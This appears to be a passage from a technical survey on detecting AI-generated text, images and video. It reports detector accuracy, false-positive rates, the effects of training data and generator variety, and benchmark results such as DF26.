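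Web pages are a hard test for detectors because they cover every topic. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open detector on 20,100 pages from a control period, chosen so that any flagged page would almost certainly be a false positive. The detector flagged 1,593 pages (7.9%). Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593.

Human writing changes over time, even when the topic stays the same. Detector developers mostly take their human examples from before 2022, because nobody can be sure whether a person wrote a more recent text. To estimate how this drift affects detectors, Ren and colleagues treated 2010 as the year language models arrived. They trained a detector on human abstracts from that year and tested it on later ones, up to 2020, which people had certainly written. The share of human sentences that it wrongly flagged rose from 14.1% to 26.6%.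 A common method for estimating how much of a literature is machine-written gave a share of 15.1% of sentences for 2020, when the true share was practically zero.

### What a little data repairs

FAID includes some extra labeled exam essays. When Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on them, its accuracy on exam essays rose from 72.7% to 91.5% for familiar models and from 67.7% to 88.2% for new ones. So RoBERTa had struggled with exam essays because they differed from its earlier training data, and training on some of them removed most of its errors.

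Ten human texts and ten machine texts from the new topic repaired much less. A network normally learns little from so few examples. Shen and colleagues therefore trained a small add-on in advance, across many topics, so that a few steps of training on a new topic would be enough to adjust it. On the left-out MAGE topics this raised the average detection rate at 1% false positives from 58.8% to 62.5%. Combining the adapted detector with the original worked better. If the original gives a text the score p, the combined score is

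w · p + (1 − w) · (score from the adapted detector), where w = 2 |p − 0.5|.

For p = 0.97 the weight w is 0.94, so the adapted detector gets only 6% of the weight. That is still enough to reorder texts that the original detector scored close together near 1. The combination caught 69.0% on average and outperformed the original on nine of the ten topics. In a test on HC3, results were about the same with five to fifty examples per class, so most of the benefit seems to come from the preparation.

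Ren and colleagues trained a detector without labels for the new text. It learns from texts known to be written by people and a batch of incoming texts of unknown origin. In training, it must classify all the known human texts as human, and as few of the incoming texts as possible. Incoming human texts resemble the known ones, so the detector still classifies them as human, but not the machine texts. When the machine texts in the batch came from a new language model, this worked about as well as training on labelled text from that model, and sometimes better.

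To handle drift in human writing, they reversed the method, starting from known machine text. The error rate on human sentences then stayed near 10% from 2010 to 2020, but this version was worse at detecting machine text. Both versions need a batch that contains plenty of similar machine text, so they would suit a journal that receives thousands of submissions better than a bank clerk checking one suspicious letter.

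### Frontier models as detectors

By December 2026, some of the best text detectors were general-purpose language models that nobody had trained for the task. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) simply asked models to judge who wrote each document, without examples or web access. They used 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including peer reviews, student essays, news and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the trained detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts known to be human-written, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

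Among a million texts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector with that performance would catch 9,700 and raise about 100 false alarms. The number of false alarms could easily be several times higher, because the rate is estimated from a single error. The documents averaged 751 words, far longer than most messages. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs.

The models may also have seen some of these public texts in training, so the researchers added 1,000 news articles published after every model's release. Gemini flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram judged human. That is about 50 times the rate on the older texts, but nobody can say which detector was right without knowing who wrote the articles.

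This ability is very recent. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o identified who had written the prose with 55% accuracy in 2024, GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% this year. In tests by Baidya and colleagues in March, open models with fewer than two billion parameters did little better than guessing. Grover detected its own articles best, but Desai and colleagues found little evidence that current models detect their own writing more easily than that of other models.

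Commercial detectors also did well in other tests on recent text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts by recent frontier models. With only 200 human texts, though, the test could have missed a false-positive rate as high as 1.5%.

The false positive rate also depends on what counts as an accusation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives for both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted. For GPTZero, also counting "mixed" labels and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when "mixed" labels counted. Applicants send several essays each, so each applicant faces this risk more than once.

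Detectors work best on English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the open detector caught 36% of the machine-generated text in languages other than English, and Pangram 4 caught 71%.

### Why language models write alike

A detector trained on ChatGPT's text can detect Llama's only if the two share patterns that human writing lacks. The models' answers do overlap in content. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave many models the same open-ended requests and measured how similar their answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two models' answers was between 71% and 82%, and some answers shared whole phrases word for word.

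Detectors can identify machine-generated ideas from content alone. Desai and colleagues included a small set of stories that people had written in their own words from a language model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a machine in 98% of these stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%.

Developers usually build a language model in two stages, and the sameness could come from either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In tuning, it learns to follow instructions and answer helpfully. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests causes in both stages, such as overlapping web text (much of it from the public archive Common Crawl), similar network designs and similar tuning methods. These causes are plausible, but outsiders can seldom check them directly because most developers keep their training data secret.

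In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) separated the effects of pretraining and tuning by tuning models on controlled sets of examples and tracking when their answers became alike. Tuning could bring out sameness and strengthen it, but the researchers found no case of the tuning examples introducing it. They also got similarly uniform answers from models that had only been pretrained, just by changing the prompt. They conclude that the sameness probably arises in pretraining. This would help explain why a detector trained on one company's model transfers to another's, since companies differ more in how they tune than in where they get their text. However, the experiment measured the content of the answers, and detectors may depend more on style.

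Some models may also resemble each other because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's output. Desai and colleagues asked frontier models to name the laboratory behind texts by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each of these companies' models has recognisable habits besides the shared ones. For the other eight laboratories, accuracy was at most 35%. The judges usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. The researchers suspect distillation is the cause. If they are right, a defender with plenty of text from Claude already has text that is fairly representative of Kimi's.

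Similarity between models does not reliably predict which new model will be hard to detect. Ren and colleagues found that detectors transferred better between models of the Gemini family than between unrelated ones. Baidya and colleagues measured how far the text of their five open models lay from ChatGPT's in DeBERTa's representations. They expected the most distant models to be the hardest to detect, but the two Qwen models lay closest and caused the biggest losses in detection performance. This may be chance, since they tested only five models and only one of six correlations was statistically significant. Until someone finds a better predictor, a defender has to collect text from each new model and test the detector on it.

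## Image detectors trained on one generator or on thousands

A company that sells an image generator can make unlimited samples of its output, so it should be able to build the best detector for it. In May 2024 OpenAI invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to apply for access to a detector for images made by DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time. According to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), an early version caught about 98% of DALL·E 3's images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images made without AI, but it flagged only 5 to 10% of images from other AI models.

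OpenAI designed the classifier to recognise only DALL·E 3 images, so the company counts flags on images from other generators as mistakes. A newspaper that used the classifier as a general test for fakes would have missed at least nine in ten of those images. It still flagged them at least ten times as often as genuine ones, which suggests that DALL·E 3 shares some traces with other models.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public website where anyone can upload an image to check it for two marks that OpenAI adds to its own images: Content Credentials, a signed record of origin stored in the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. A screenshot destroys the signed record, but the watermark is more likely to survive. If the tool finds neither mark, it gives no verdict. Since July it has also accepted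 audio, and other companies can build it into their own software.

At launch the tool covered only content from OpenAI. A bank can use it to confirm that a picture came from ChatGPT, but not to identify a picture from an open model that a fraudster runs at home. To detect those pictures, the bank needs a detector trained on examples.

### What an image detector learns

Many generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it step by step into a full picture. This enlargement, called upsampling, spreads each number over neighbouring pixels at regular distances, which can leave a faint repeating pattern. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) looked for this pattern by subtracting a blurred copy from each image, averaging what was left over 2,000 images from the same generator, and measuring how strongly the average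 repeated at each distance. Two GANs, StarGAN and CycleGAN, left a distinct pattern, but diffusion models did not, and their images looked much like genuine photographs on this test.

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, remove noise from a compressed version of the picture, then use a second network, the decoder, to expand the result to full size. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on marks that decoders leave. In tests on 21 generators, its AUROC was at least 0.999 on every latent diffusion model but 0.856 on Hourglass, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and has no decoder. Decoder marks don't fully explain the results, because the detector also did almost perfectly on two GANs, which have no such decoder either.

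A detector may also learn a quirk of how its training data was assembled. GenImage, a popular collection of more than a million generated images, has a compression bias. If the genuine photographs are JPEG files and the fakes are not, a network can score well by recognising JPEG compression, and it will then accept fakes saved as JPEGs. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) removed this clue by compressing all of GenImage's fakes in the same way before testing.

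Compression can also erase the traces that a detector needs. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, tested a detector called NPR, which looks for signs of upsampling in the relations between neighbouring pixels. It classified 99.95% of images correctly when the fakes came from an early latent diffusion model and were PNG files, which lose no detail. On JPEG images from four versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022 and 2023, its accuracy was 49.5%, no better than guessing. Compression is the likely cause, though the JPEG images also came from a different collection. The novelty of the models can't explain the drop, because NPR reached 83% on PNG images from FLUX.1, which came out in 2024.

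### One training generator, many test generators

In the standard experiment, researchers train a detector on a single generator and test it on many others. Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues established this approach in 2020 with *CNN-generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now*. They trained ResNet-50, a common image-classification network, on 360,000 images from a GAN called ProGAN and the same number of real photographs. They also blurred or compressed images during training, which was essential for good results on other generators. Their detector, usually called CNNSpot, recognised images from several other GANs.

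Ojha and colleagues then tested the same network on newer kinds of generator and reported its average precision. To compute this, one sorts the images from most to least suspicious, notes at each fake what share of the images up to that point are fake, and averages these shares. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three genuine images score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average precision is about 81 out of 100. Guessing gives about 50 when half the images are fake. Mean average precision is the average of this figure over several generators.

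The trained network's mean average precision was 94.19 on GANs. It fell to 75.51 on diffusion models and DALL-E mini, which builds a picture piece by piece, the way a language model writes text.

A detector trained on ProGAN's images, with its threshold also set on them, caught 59% of the fakes from GauGAN, another GAN, but only 3% of those from a latent diffusion model. In both tests, it correctly classified more than 99% of the genuine images. To find out why it missed so many fakes, Ojha and colleagues plotted how the network represented real and fake images. ProGAN's fakes formed a tight cluster, while the diffusion fakes were mixed in with the genuine photographs. The network had learned what ProGAN's images have in common and treated everything else as genuine. Text detectors tested on unfamiliar topics made the opposite mistake and classified most human writing as machine-generated.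 A bank that uses a detector on new kinds of material can therefore end up accepting fakes or rejecting honest customers.

A better threshold would not have been enough. Even when the researchers used each test set to choose its own best threshold, the network's average accuracy over 19 sets rose only from 64.7% to 76.3%.

For their own detector, they left CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, unchanged and trained only one small layer on top to separate ProGAN's images from genuine ones. Its mean average precision was 99.31 on GANs and 95.00 on the newer kinds of generator. When they instead trained the whole CLIP network on ProGAN's images, it did worse than ResNet-50. They argue that a network trained on one generator's fakes learns to detect only that generator's traces, whereas CLIP's original features still contain other information about the picture.

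This detector's earlier performance did not hold up in later tests. When Wang and colleagues tested it on images from FLUX.1, it classified 50.04% correctly, with an average precision of 55. Miyachi and Uys quote an AUROC of 0.56 for it on images from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated online.

Newer designs do far better on the original experiment. Uddin, Tasnim and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?*, run each image through five other generative models that sharpen, brighten or repair it, and train a network to compare the original with the results. They expect a generated picture to change differently from a photograph, much as machine-written text changes less than human text when a language model rewrites it. Trained only on ProGAN, their detector GenRes++ averaged 95.7% accuracy over the 19 test sets, against 81.4% for the unchanged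 CLIP network and 69.6% for CNNSpot. But one of the sets is ProGAN itself, and the newest generators in the collection are several years old, so the result is weak evidence of how well GenRes++ would detect images from FLUX.1, and weaker still for a generator from late 2026.

Another 2026 detector starts from the observation that generators are bad at plain surfaces. Zhang, Ma and Cao (2026), in *EIB-Net*, argue that training pushes a generator to get the whole scene right and corrects it only weakly on areas such as a clear sky or a smooth wall. Such areas come out too smooth and lack the fine noise of a photograph. EIB-Net cuts each image into 16 patches and measures their roughness. For every pixel value x it computes

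|4x − (sum of the four neighbouring values)|,

adds a similar term for the diagonal neighbours with a weight of about 0.7, and sums the results over the patch. A pixel with value 100 whose four neighbours are all 98 adds 8 to the first term, and a perfectly flat area adds nothing. Only the smoothest patch goes to the classifying network.

Zhang and colleagues trained EIB-Net on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on the eight generators in GenImage. It reached 99.89% accuracy on its training generator. They report an average of 83.51% across unseen generators, but that average includes Stable Diffusion 1.4. The other seven average 81.17%. Two of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the Chinese model Wukong, resemble the training generator so closely that EIB-Net scored over 99.8% on both. On the remaining five it averaged 73.7%, compared with 60.4% for a ResNet-50 given the whole image. These figures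 may still be too high, because Zhang and colleagues mention no step to remove GenImage's compression bias.

Another test kept the generator the same and changed the subject of the pictures. The detectors trained on bedrooms, some real and some generated by a diffusion model called ADM. They were then tested on ADM's pictures of the many objects and animals in ImageNet, a standard photo collection. With a fifth of the training data, ResNet-50 classified every bedroom in the validation set correctly but only 64.7% of the new pictures. EIB-Net fell from 100% to 86.7%. The attacker's generator is therefore of limited use to a bank that trains on pictures of the wrong subjects. Text detectors likewise lost far more performance on a new topic than on a new language model.

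### Training on thousands of generators

If a detector trained on one generator learns that generator's peculiarities, training on many should make it learn what the generators have in common. *Community Forensics* (Park and Owens, 2024) tested this with a collection of 2.7 million images from 4,803 models, about 34 times as many models as the largest earlier collection.

Nearly all the models came from Hugging Face, a website where people share them. A program downloaded 4,763 latent diffusion models in order of popularity, read the recommended settings from each model's page, and generated about 400 images with each. Many are versions of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists have adapted to particular styles or subjects. Park and Owens chose another 19 models by hand, including GANs and diffusion models that work on pixels, and took about 40,000 images from each. They kept the last 21 models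 for testing, including commercial ones such as Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Google's Imagen 3. They saved the generated images without compression wherever they could.

The table shows how detectors with different training data performed on those 21 unseen generators. RED140 is an earlier collection with 1,000 images from each of 140 generators. The detectors also use different networks, so the comparison is rough.

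| Training data | Training generators | Fake training images | Mean average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (CNNSpot) | 1 | 360,000 | 53.7 | 51.3% |
| ProGAN (unchanged CLIP) | 1 | 360,000 | 59.2 | 54.0% |
| RED140 | 140 | 140,000 | 76.4 | 56.2% |
| GenImage | 8 | 1.4 million | 91.2 | 81.8% |
| Community Forensics | 4,782 | 2.7 million | 98.7 | 89.2% |

Training on GenImage's eight generators gave much better results than training on RED140's 140, so the number of generators can't be all that matters. GenImage includes Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which are closely related to several of the test generators, and that probably matters more than the number.

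Park and Owens kept the training set at 100,000 fake images and varied only the number of latent diffusion models that generated them, from 3 to 3,333. They repeated each step with ten random selections of models. Detection improved steadily up to about 1,000 models and then flattened. The largest gains were on images from GANs and pixel-based diffusion models, although the training set contained neither.

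Adding more generators to the training set helps a detector even when they are near-copies of one architecture. Park and Owens suggest that each model may add variety through the content of its pictures, its developer's resizing or compression of images, or small changes to the design. A detector trained on three models can succeed by memorising these quirks, but with a thousand models each quirk appears in few of the fakes, so the network gains more from traces that all the fakes share.

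Adding images from the same few models helps a detector much less than adding models. In one comparison, training on images from 1,000 randomly chosen models always produced a better detector than training on the same number of images from the 10 most downloaded models. Gains from adding images levelled off at about 27,000. The difference was larger in accuracy than in average precision, which suggests that variety also helps set the right threshold for unseen generators.

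A detector gains more from training on different kinds of generator than on more variants of one kind. Using fewer than half as many images, a detector trained on the 19 hand-picked models did about as well on commercial generators as one trained on all 4,763 downloaded models. Training on both groups gave the best result. For a bank with little time, a couple of dozen varied generators look like a better start than thousands of variants of Stable Diffusion.

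This variety also changed which training method worked best. Ojha and colleagues had done well by freezing CLIP, leaving its weights unchanged, but Park and Owens found that freezing the network consistently made results worse. The two findings are compatible. Freezing keeps the network from learning one generator's peculiarities, but it reduces accuracy once the training set is varied enough to prevent that by itself. Park and Owens also found that it mattered little whether the genuine photographs matched the fakes in subject. That seems to conflict with the bedroom experiment, but their training pictures covered a far wider range of subjects.

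Details near the scale of single pixels still mattered. Raising the input resolution from 224×224 to 384×384 pixels increased accuracy on the unseen generators from 86.1% to 89.2%. The higher-resolution detector misclassifies about one image in nine. Park and Owens say their classifiers are not meant for direct use, since an error could mean accusing an artist of faking a picture.

### Steering a generator towards the detector's mistakes

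Collecting more models adds only limited variety, because each one normally produces only its most typical pictures. Cao and colleagues reasoned that a single diffusion model can make many more kinds of image than people usually get from it, and that some of these would resemble the output of other generators. Their method, PROBE, uses the detector to find these images.

PROBE first trains an ordinary detector on genuine photographs and images from one generator, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. It then attaches a LoRA to the generator and trains this add-on to fool the detector. If the detector gives an image the probability p of being fake, the generator's penalty is

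−log(1 − p).

The generator receives a penalty of 3.0 for an image that the detector rates 95% likely to be fake and 0.1 for one rated 10% likely, so it drifts towards images that pass as genuine. With this penalty alone, it would soon produce rubbish that fools the detector, so a second penalty grows as the image moves away from what the unaltered generator would have made from the same prompt and starting noise. A fixed image-recognition network measures that distance, which therefore reflects visible features more than individual pixels. Finally, the detector trains on 20,000 of the resulting fakes, an equal number of genuine photographs and its original training data.

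Cao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on fakes and the accuracy on genuine images, over seven collections. PROBE raised it from 63.5% to 78.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It also raised it from 87.4% to 93.9% for DINOv2, a much larger network pretrained on a vast number of images and then trained on photographs that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had reconstructed. The table gives the results for some of the unseen generators.

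| Generator | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with PROBE | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 62.2 | 93.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 |
| DALL·E 3 | 54.5 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 99.4 |
| Midjourney | 72.7 | 90.7 | 84.0 | 98.8 |
| FLUX | 55.0 | 76.8 | 49.3 | 66.8 |
| Firefly | 49.0 | 46.9 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
| BigGAN | 50.0 | 49.4 | 80.2 | 95.0 |

Most of the gain comes from steering the generator, and the rest from the extra data. On five of the collections, 20,000 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised ResNet-50's average from 62.9% to 67.5%, while the same number of steered images raised it to 76.0%. Steering adds little computing time. Making 20,000 ordinary images took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, and PROBE took 25.

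PROBE did not help ResNet-50 detect images from BigGAN, an older GAN whose images have a grid-like pattern that the steered images lack. The larger network handled BigGAN images, probably because it had already learned much more about images. Both networks still had difficulty with FLUX images.

Cao and colleagues also tried steering a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different architecture from version 1.4. It gave 76.2%, slightly less than the 78.1% from version 1.4. Dividing the same number of images among three versions gave 80.2%, which fits the finding that variety matters more than the number of images.

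The researchers checked accuracy on all the datasets after each round of training and used early stopping, so the test images may have influenced when training ended. This would inflate the results somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 14.6 points. ResNet-50's mean average precision also rose from 73.5 to 84.7, so the gain does not come only from a shift in the threshold.

PROBE is evidence that many failures on unseen generators come from a mismatch between training and test images. Fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised accuracy on DALL·E 3 from 54.5% to 90.2%, so DALL·E 3's images must have contained usable traces that the detector had not learned to look for. PROBE has to alter the generator itself, which gives defenders a reason to want open weights, but a fraudster with the same weights can steer the model against a detector in the same way.

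### Updating the detector as generators appear

No training set covers next year's generators, so the alternative is to keep retraining. In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2023), Epstein and colleagues ordered 14 generators by release date, trained a detector on those available up to a certain date, and tested it on later ones. Their approach retrains on every image collected so far, which takes more computation with each new generator.

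Training a detector only on the newest generator takes little compute, but the detector becomes less accurate on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues measured this loss using 27 generators released between October 2017 and August 2024. They trained a detector on ProGAN first, then introduced the others in order of release. Whenever its accuracy on a new generator fell below 90%, they updated it with between 100 and 1,000 images, some of them real. After the last update, a detector trained on each new generator in turn averaged 73.9% accuracy across all the generators it had learned from, compared with 96.0% for one retrained from scratch on all the data.

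Their own method reached about 92%. It penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier generators, and then averages the old and new networks. After T rounds of training the result is

(T − 1)/T · old weights + 1/T · new weights,

so in the tenth round the new network counts for a tenth. It also keeps 500 old images and mixes them into each update. A much simpler method came close. Mixing a random tenth of the earlier training images into each update, with no other precautions, gave 90.7%.

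Only 13 of the 26 later generators required an update. After the detector had learned from Stable Diffusion 3.0, its accuracy stayed above 90% on FLUX.1, though it had seen none of that model's images. This supports the idea that related models share traces. It also makes the task easier for a defender, who can buy a few hundred images from a closed model without having its weights. But the final averages cover only generators the detector had learned from, and 90% accuracy is a low standard for a bank. If the detector were wrong equally often on real and generated images, it would falsely flag a tenth of honest customers.

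Miyachi and Uys continually update a commercial detector by building each new version on the winning entries from an open competition. Some participants submit fakes, others submit detectors, and the organisers refresh the test material about every four hours. Makers of fakes earn more when their images fool the current detectors, which encourages them to use the newest generators.

The researchers tested successive versions of their detector, and each newer version did better. Unlike the oldest version, the later ones had trained on other images from the same generator families as the test images, though not on the test images themselves. The test therefore measures how much training on samples from the attacker's generators helps, but some of the gain may come from changes in the detector's design, which the researchers did not hold fixed.

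They also tested the April 2026 version on 16,068 images that participants made more than two months later. It caught 92.3% of them, and the rate hardly changed over the three weeks of the test. All of the images were fake, so the test did not measure how many genuine images the detector would have flagged at the threshold used. Pictures in which a generator had filled in only one region were harder to detect. In a separate test, the detector caught 41% of the fakes made with LaMa, a tool that fills in regions this way, although its AUROC on them was 0.98. It ranked nearly all of them above the genuine images, but most scored below the fixed threshold of 0.5, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

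## Video detectors facing the generators of 2026

Park and Owens could train an image detector on thousands of downloaded generators. Developers of video detectors have far fewer to choose from, because the strongest video models are mostly paid services and an open model can take half an hour on a data-centre chip to generate a five-second clip. Video detectors will therefore often encounter clips from generators they weren't trained on.

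Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested how detectors cope with this. Their collection, released in September, contains 271 genuine and 2,420 generated clips, each showing one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. Google's Gemini 2.5 described each genuine clip from four of its frames. The researchers gave that description to every generator, so the genuine and generated clips show similar scenes.

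The generated clips came from seven video models. Three are open: HunyuanVideo 1.5 from Tencent, Wan 2.2 from Alibaba and LTX 2.3, an earlier release of LTX-2.5. These made clips both from the description alone (text-to-video) and by animating the first frame of the genuine clip (image-to-video). The other four, Grok Imagine 1.0, Kling 3.0, Google's Veo 3.1 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6, are commercial services and made clips only from text.

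### Detectors trained on face swaps

The researchers first tested nine published detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real videos with faces altered by software. Most of the nine do well on newer face forgeries. DFD-FCG, which analyzes how frames change over time, had an AUROC of 0.943 on Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of face swaps and animated faces. On DF26 its AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing. The best of the nine, GenD-PE, reached 0.697, and Effort scored 0.440.

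These averages combine very different results for different generators. DFD-FCG had an AUROC of 0.765 on HunyuanVideo's text-to-video clips but 0.205 on Grok Imagine's, so when a genuine clip was paired with a Grok clip, it rated the genuine one as more suspicious about four times in five. Reversing its scores would raise its AUROC on Grok to 0.795 but lower it on HunyuanVideo to 0.235.

A face swap leaves most of the original recording intact, so a detector can look for the places where the new face meets the old picture. A text-to-video model generates the whole scene, so there is no such join. *SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 detectors on 20,445 clips of people made with eight open video models, and found further evidence that the two kinds of fake have little in common. The detectors that analyse faces scored 0.13 to 0.55 lower in AUROC than on FaceForensics++,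 and heavy compression lowered their scores by a further 0.23 on average. Training the detectors further on the new clips closed the gap but made them worse on the older forgeries, which is a problem for banks because they still receive doctored selfies.

Both detectors in DF26 that compare frames over time did much better on the open models than on the commercial ones. One of them, PwTF-DVD, had an AUROC of 0.705 on open models and 0.483 on commercial ones. Part of this gap may come from compression. The genuine clips average 3.26 megabits per second, the open models' clips 0.70 to 1.21, and the commercial clips 2.59 to 4.88. A detector that reacts to heavy compression would tend to flag the open models' clips for a reason unrelated to how the models work.

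### Where people and detectors disagree

Shykula and colleagues also showed muted five-second clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and 76.0% of the genuine clips. They did worst on image-to-video clips from LTX 2.3, calling only 25.2% of them fake. They also called 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so they were in effect unable to tell these clips from real ones.

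Detectors found the same clips comparatively easy. GenD-PE reached 0.815 on them and DFD-HR reached 0.838, both well above their averages for DF26. The pattern was reversed for Grok Imagine's clips. People recognised 76.5% of them, while the best of the nine detectors had an AUROC of only 0.665.

A generator can leave traces that people cannot see, and a fake that looks clumsy to a person can pass a detector. How well a bank's staff spot a generator's fakes is therefore a poor guide to how well the bank's detector will. The bank also has a reason to use both, since each can catch some fakes that the other misses.

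### Retraining on a single open generator

To find out how much of the failure came from old training data, the researchers retrained GenD-PE on DF26 three times, each time using image-to-video clips from one open model. They started from GenD-PE's general-purpose image network, without its training on face swaps, and used only the podium clips, which they call official statements. They then tested each detector on the other two scenes, home recordings and studio interviews.

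The training set had only about six minutes of genuine footage and six minutes of fakes. DF26 has 71 genuine podium clips, and each open model made one fake to match each clip. Many of the clips show the same few public figures. At 12 minutes a clip on one data-centre chip, HunyuanVideo could produce all 71 fakes in about 14 hours. GenD's training method adjusts only the network's normalisation layers, a small share of its weights, which may be why so little data changed the results at all.

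The table gives the AUROC of the original detector and of the three retrained ones.

| Test clips | Trained on FaceForensics++ | Trained on HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Trained on Wan 2.2 | Trained on LTX 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 0.665 | 0.968 | 0.885 | 0.747 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.710 | 0.699 | 0.506 | 0.655 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.766 | 0.956 | 0.805 | 0.730 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.883 | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.743 |
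| HunyuanVideo 1.5, image-to-video | 0.685 | 0.832 | 0.673 | 0.506 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5, text-to-video | 0.887 | 0.853 | 0.781 | 0.803 |
| Wan 2.2, image-to-video | 0.691 | 0.658 | 0.784 | 0.604 |
| Wan 2.2, text-to-video | 0.652 | 0.841 | 0.836 | 0.713 |
| LTX 2.3, image-to-video | 0.865 | 0.670 | 0.706 | 0.785 |
| LTX 2.3, text-to-video | 0.798 | 0.824 | 0.803 | 0.940 |
| Average | 0.760 | 0.823 | 0.766 | 0.723 |

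The defender did not need the attacker's generator. The detector trained on HunyuanVideo reached 0.968 on clips from Grok Imagine and 0.956 on clips from Veo 3.1, although its training data included no clips from either. It did worse on HunyuanVideo's own image-to-video clips, at 0.832.

Training a detector on a generator's own clips did not guarantee better detection of them. The detector trained on LTX's image-to-video clips scored 0.785 on new clips of the same kind, while the original detector, trained on face swaps from 2019, scored 0.865. Training on LTX also lowered the average score over all ten sets from 0.760 to 0.723. None of the retrained detectors beat the original on Kling.

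Training on the fraudster's own model still helped when the amount of training data was held equal. On each open model's image-to-video clips, the best of the three retrained detectors was the one trained on that model. Its lead over the next best was 0.159 for HunyuanVideo, 0.126 for Wan 2.2 and 0.079 for LTX. A defender who can make only 71 fakes and knows which model the fraudster uses should make them with that model. If the fraudster could be using any of the ten, HunyuanVideo was the best choice, but the defender could not have predicted this from its price, maker or popularity. Even a shared maker was a weak guide, since the detector trained on Alibaba's Wan 2.2 did worse on Alibaba's Wan 2.6 than the one trained on Tencent's HunyuanVideo.

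Small differences in the table mean little. When the researchers resampled DF26, the AUROC for a single generator typically varied by about 0.04 or 0.05 in either direction, and a fresh training run on 142 clips could shift it further. The jump from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok is far too large to come from such variation. Compression does not explain it either, because the bitrate of Grok's clips is several times that of the HunyuanVideo fakes and close to that of the genuine clips.

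A bank most needs to know what share of fakes a detector catches at a 1% false-positive rate, but the experiment's test has only 200 genuine clips, too few to measure this reliably.

### Nearer to the real clips or to the fakes

In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (June 2026), Pagon, Shen and colleagues tried to explain why some unseen generators are easy to detect and others hard. They took large networks that had learned from ordinary video, images or speech, without labels for fakes, and left them unchanged. Such a network turns each clip into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and similar clips get similar lists. They trained only a small linear classifier on these representations, as Ojha and colleagues had done with CLIP.

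This simple detector was trained on genuine videos and fakes from one open model, Open-Sora, then tested on the 31 generators in a collection called AIGVDBench. Its average AUROC was 0.885, close to the 0.898 of the best specialised detector.

The researchers then treated each generator's clips as a cloud of points and measured the distance between clouds. If each clip were a single number, the distance between two clouds with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ would be

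d = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

The full version, called the Fréchet distance, does the same for thousands of numbers at once and takes account of how they vary together. For a new generator g, the distance margin is

Δ(g) = d_real(g) − d_fake(g),

where d_real(g) is the distance from the new generator's clips to the genuine training clips and d_fake(g) is the distance to the nearest group of training fakes. A positive margin means that the new fakes lie closer to the old fakes than to genuine material.

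Suppose the genuine clips centre on 0 and the training fakes on 10, with equal spreads, and the detector's threshold is halfway between them, at 5. A new generator's margin is its squared distance from the genuine centre minus its squared distance from the training fakes' centre. A generator centred on 8 has a margin of 64 − 4 = 60, and the detector will catch most of its clips. A generator centred on 3 has a margin of 9 − 49 = −40, and most of its clips will pass as genuine.

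The margin predicted the order of difficulty well. The rank correlation between margin and detection performance reached 0.94 for video, 0.78 for speech and 0.73 for face forgeries, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. These are the highest values across all the layers of each network, so they overstate how well the method works. At the layer where the face detector worked best, the correlation was only 0.27.

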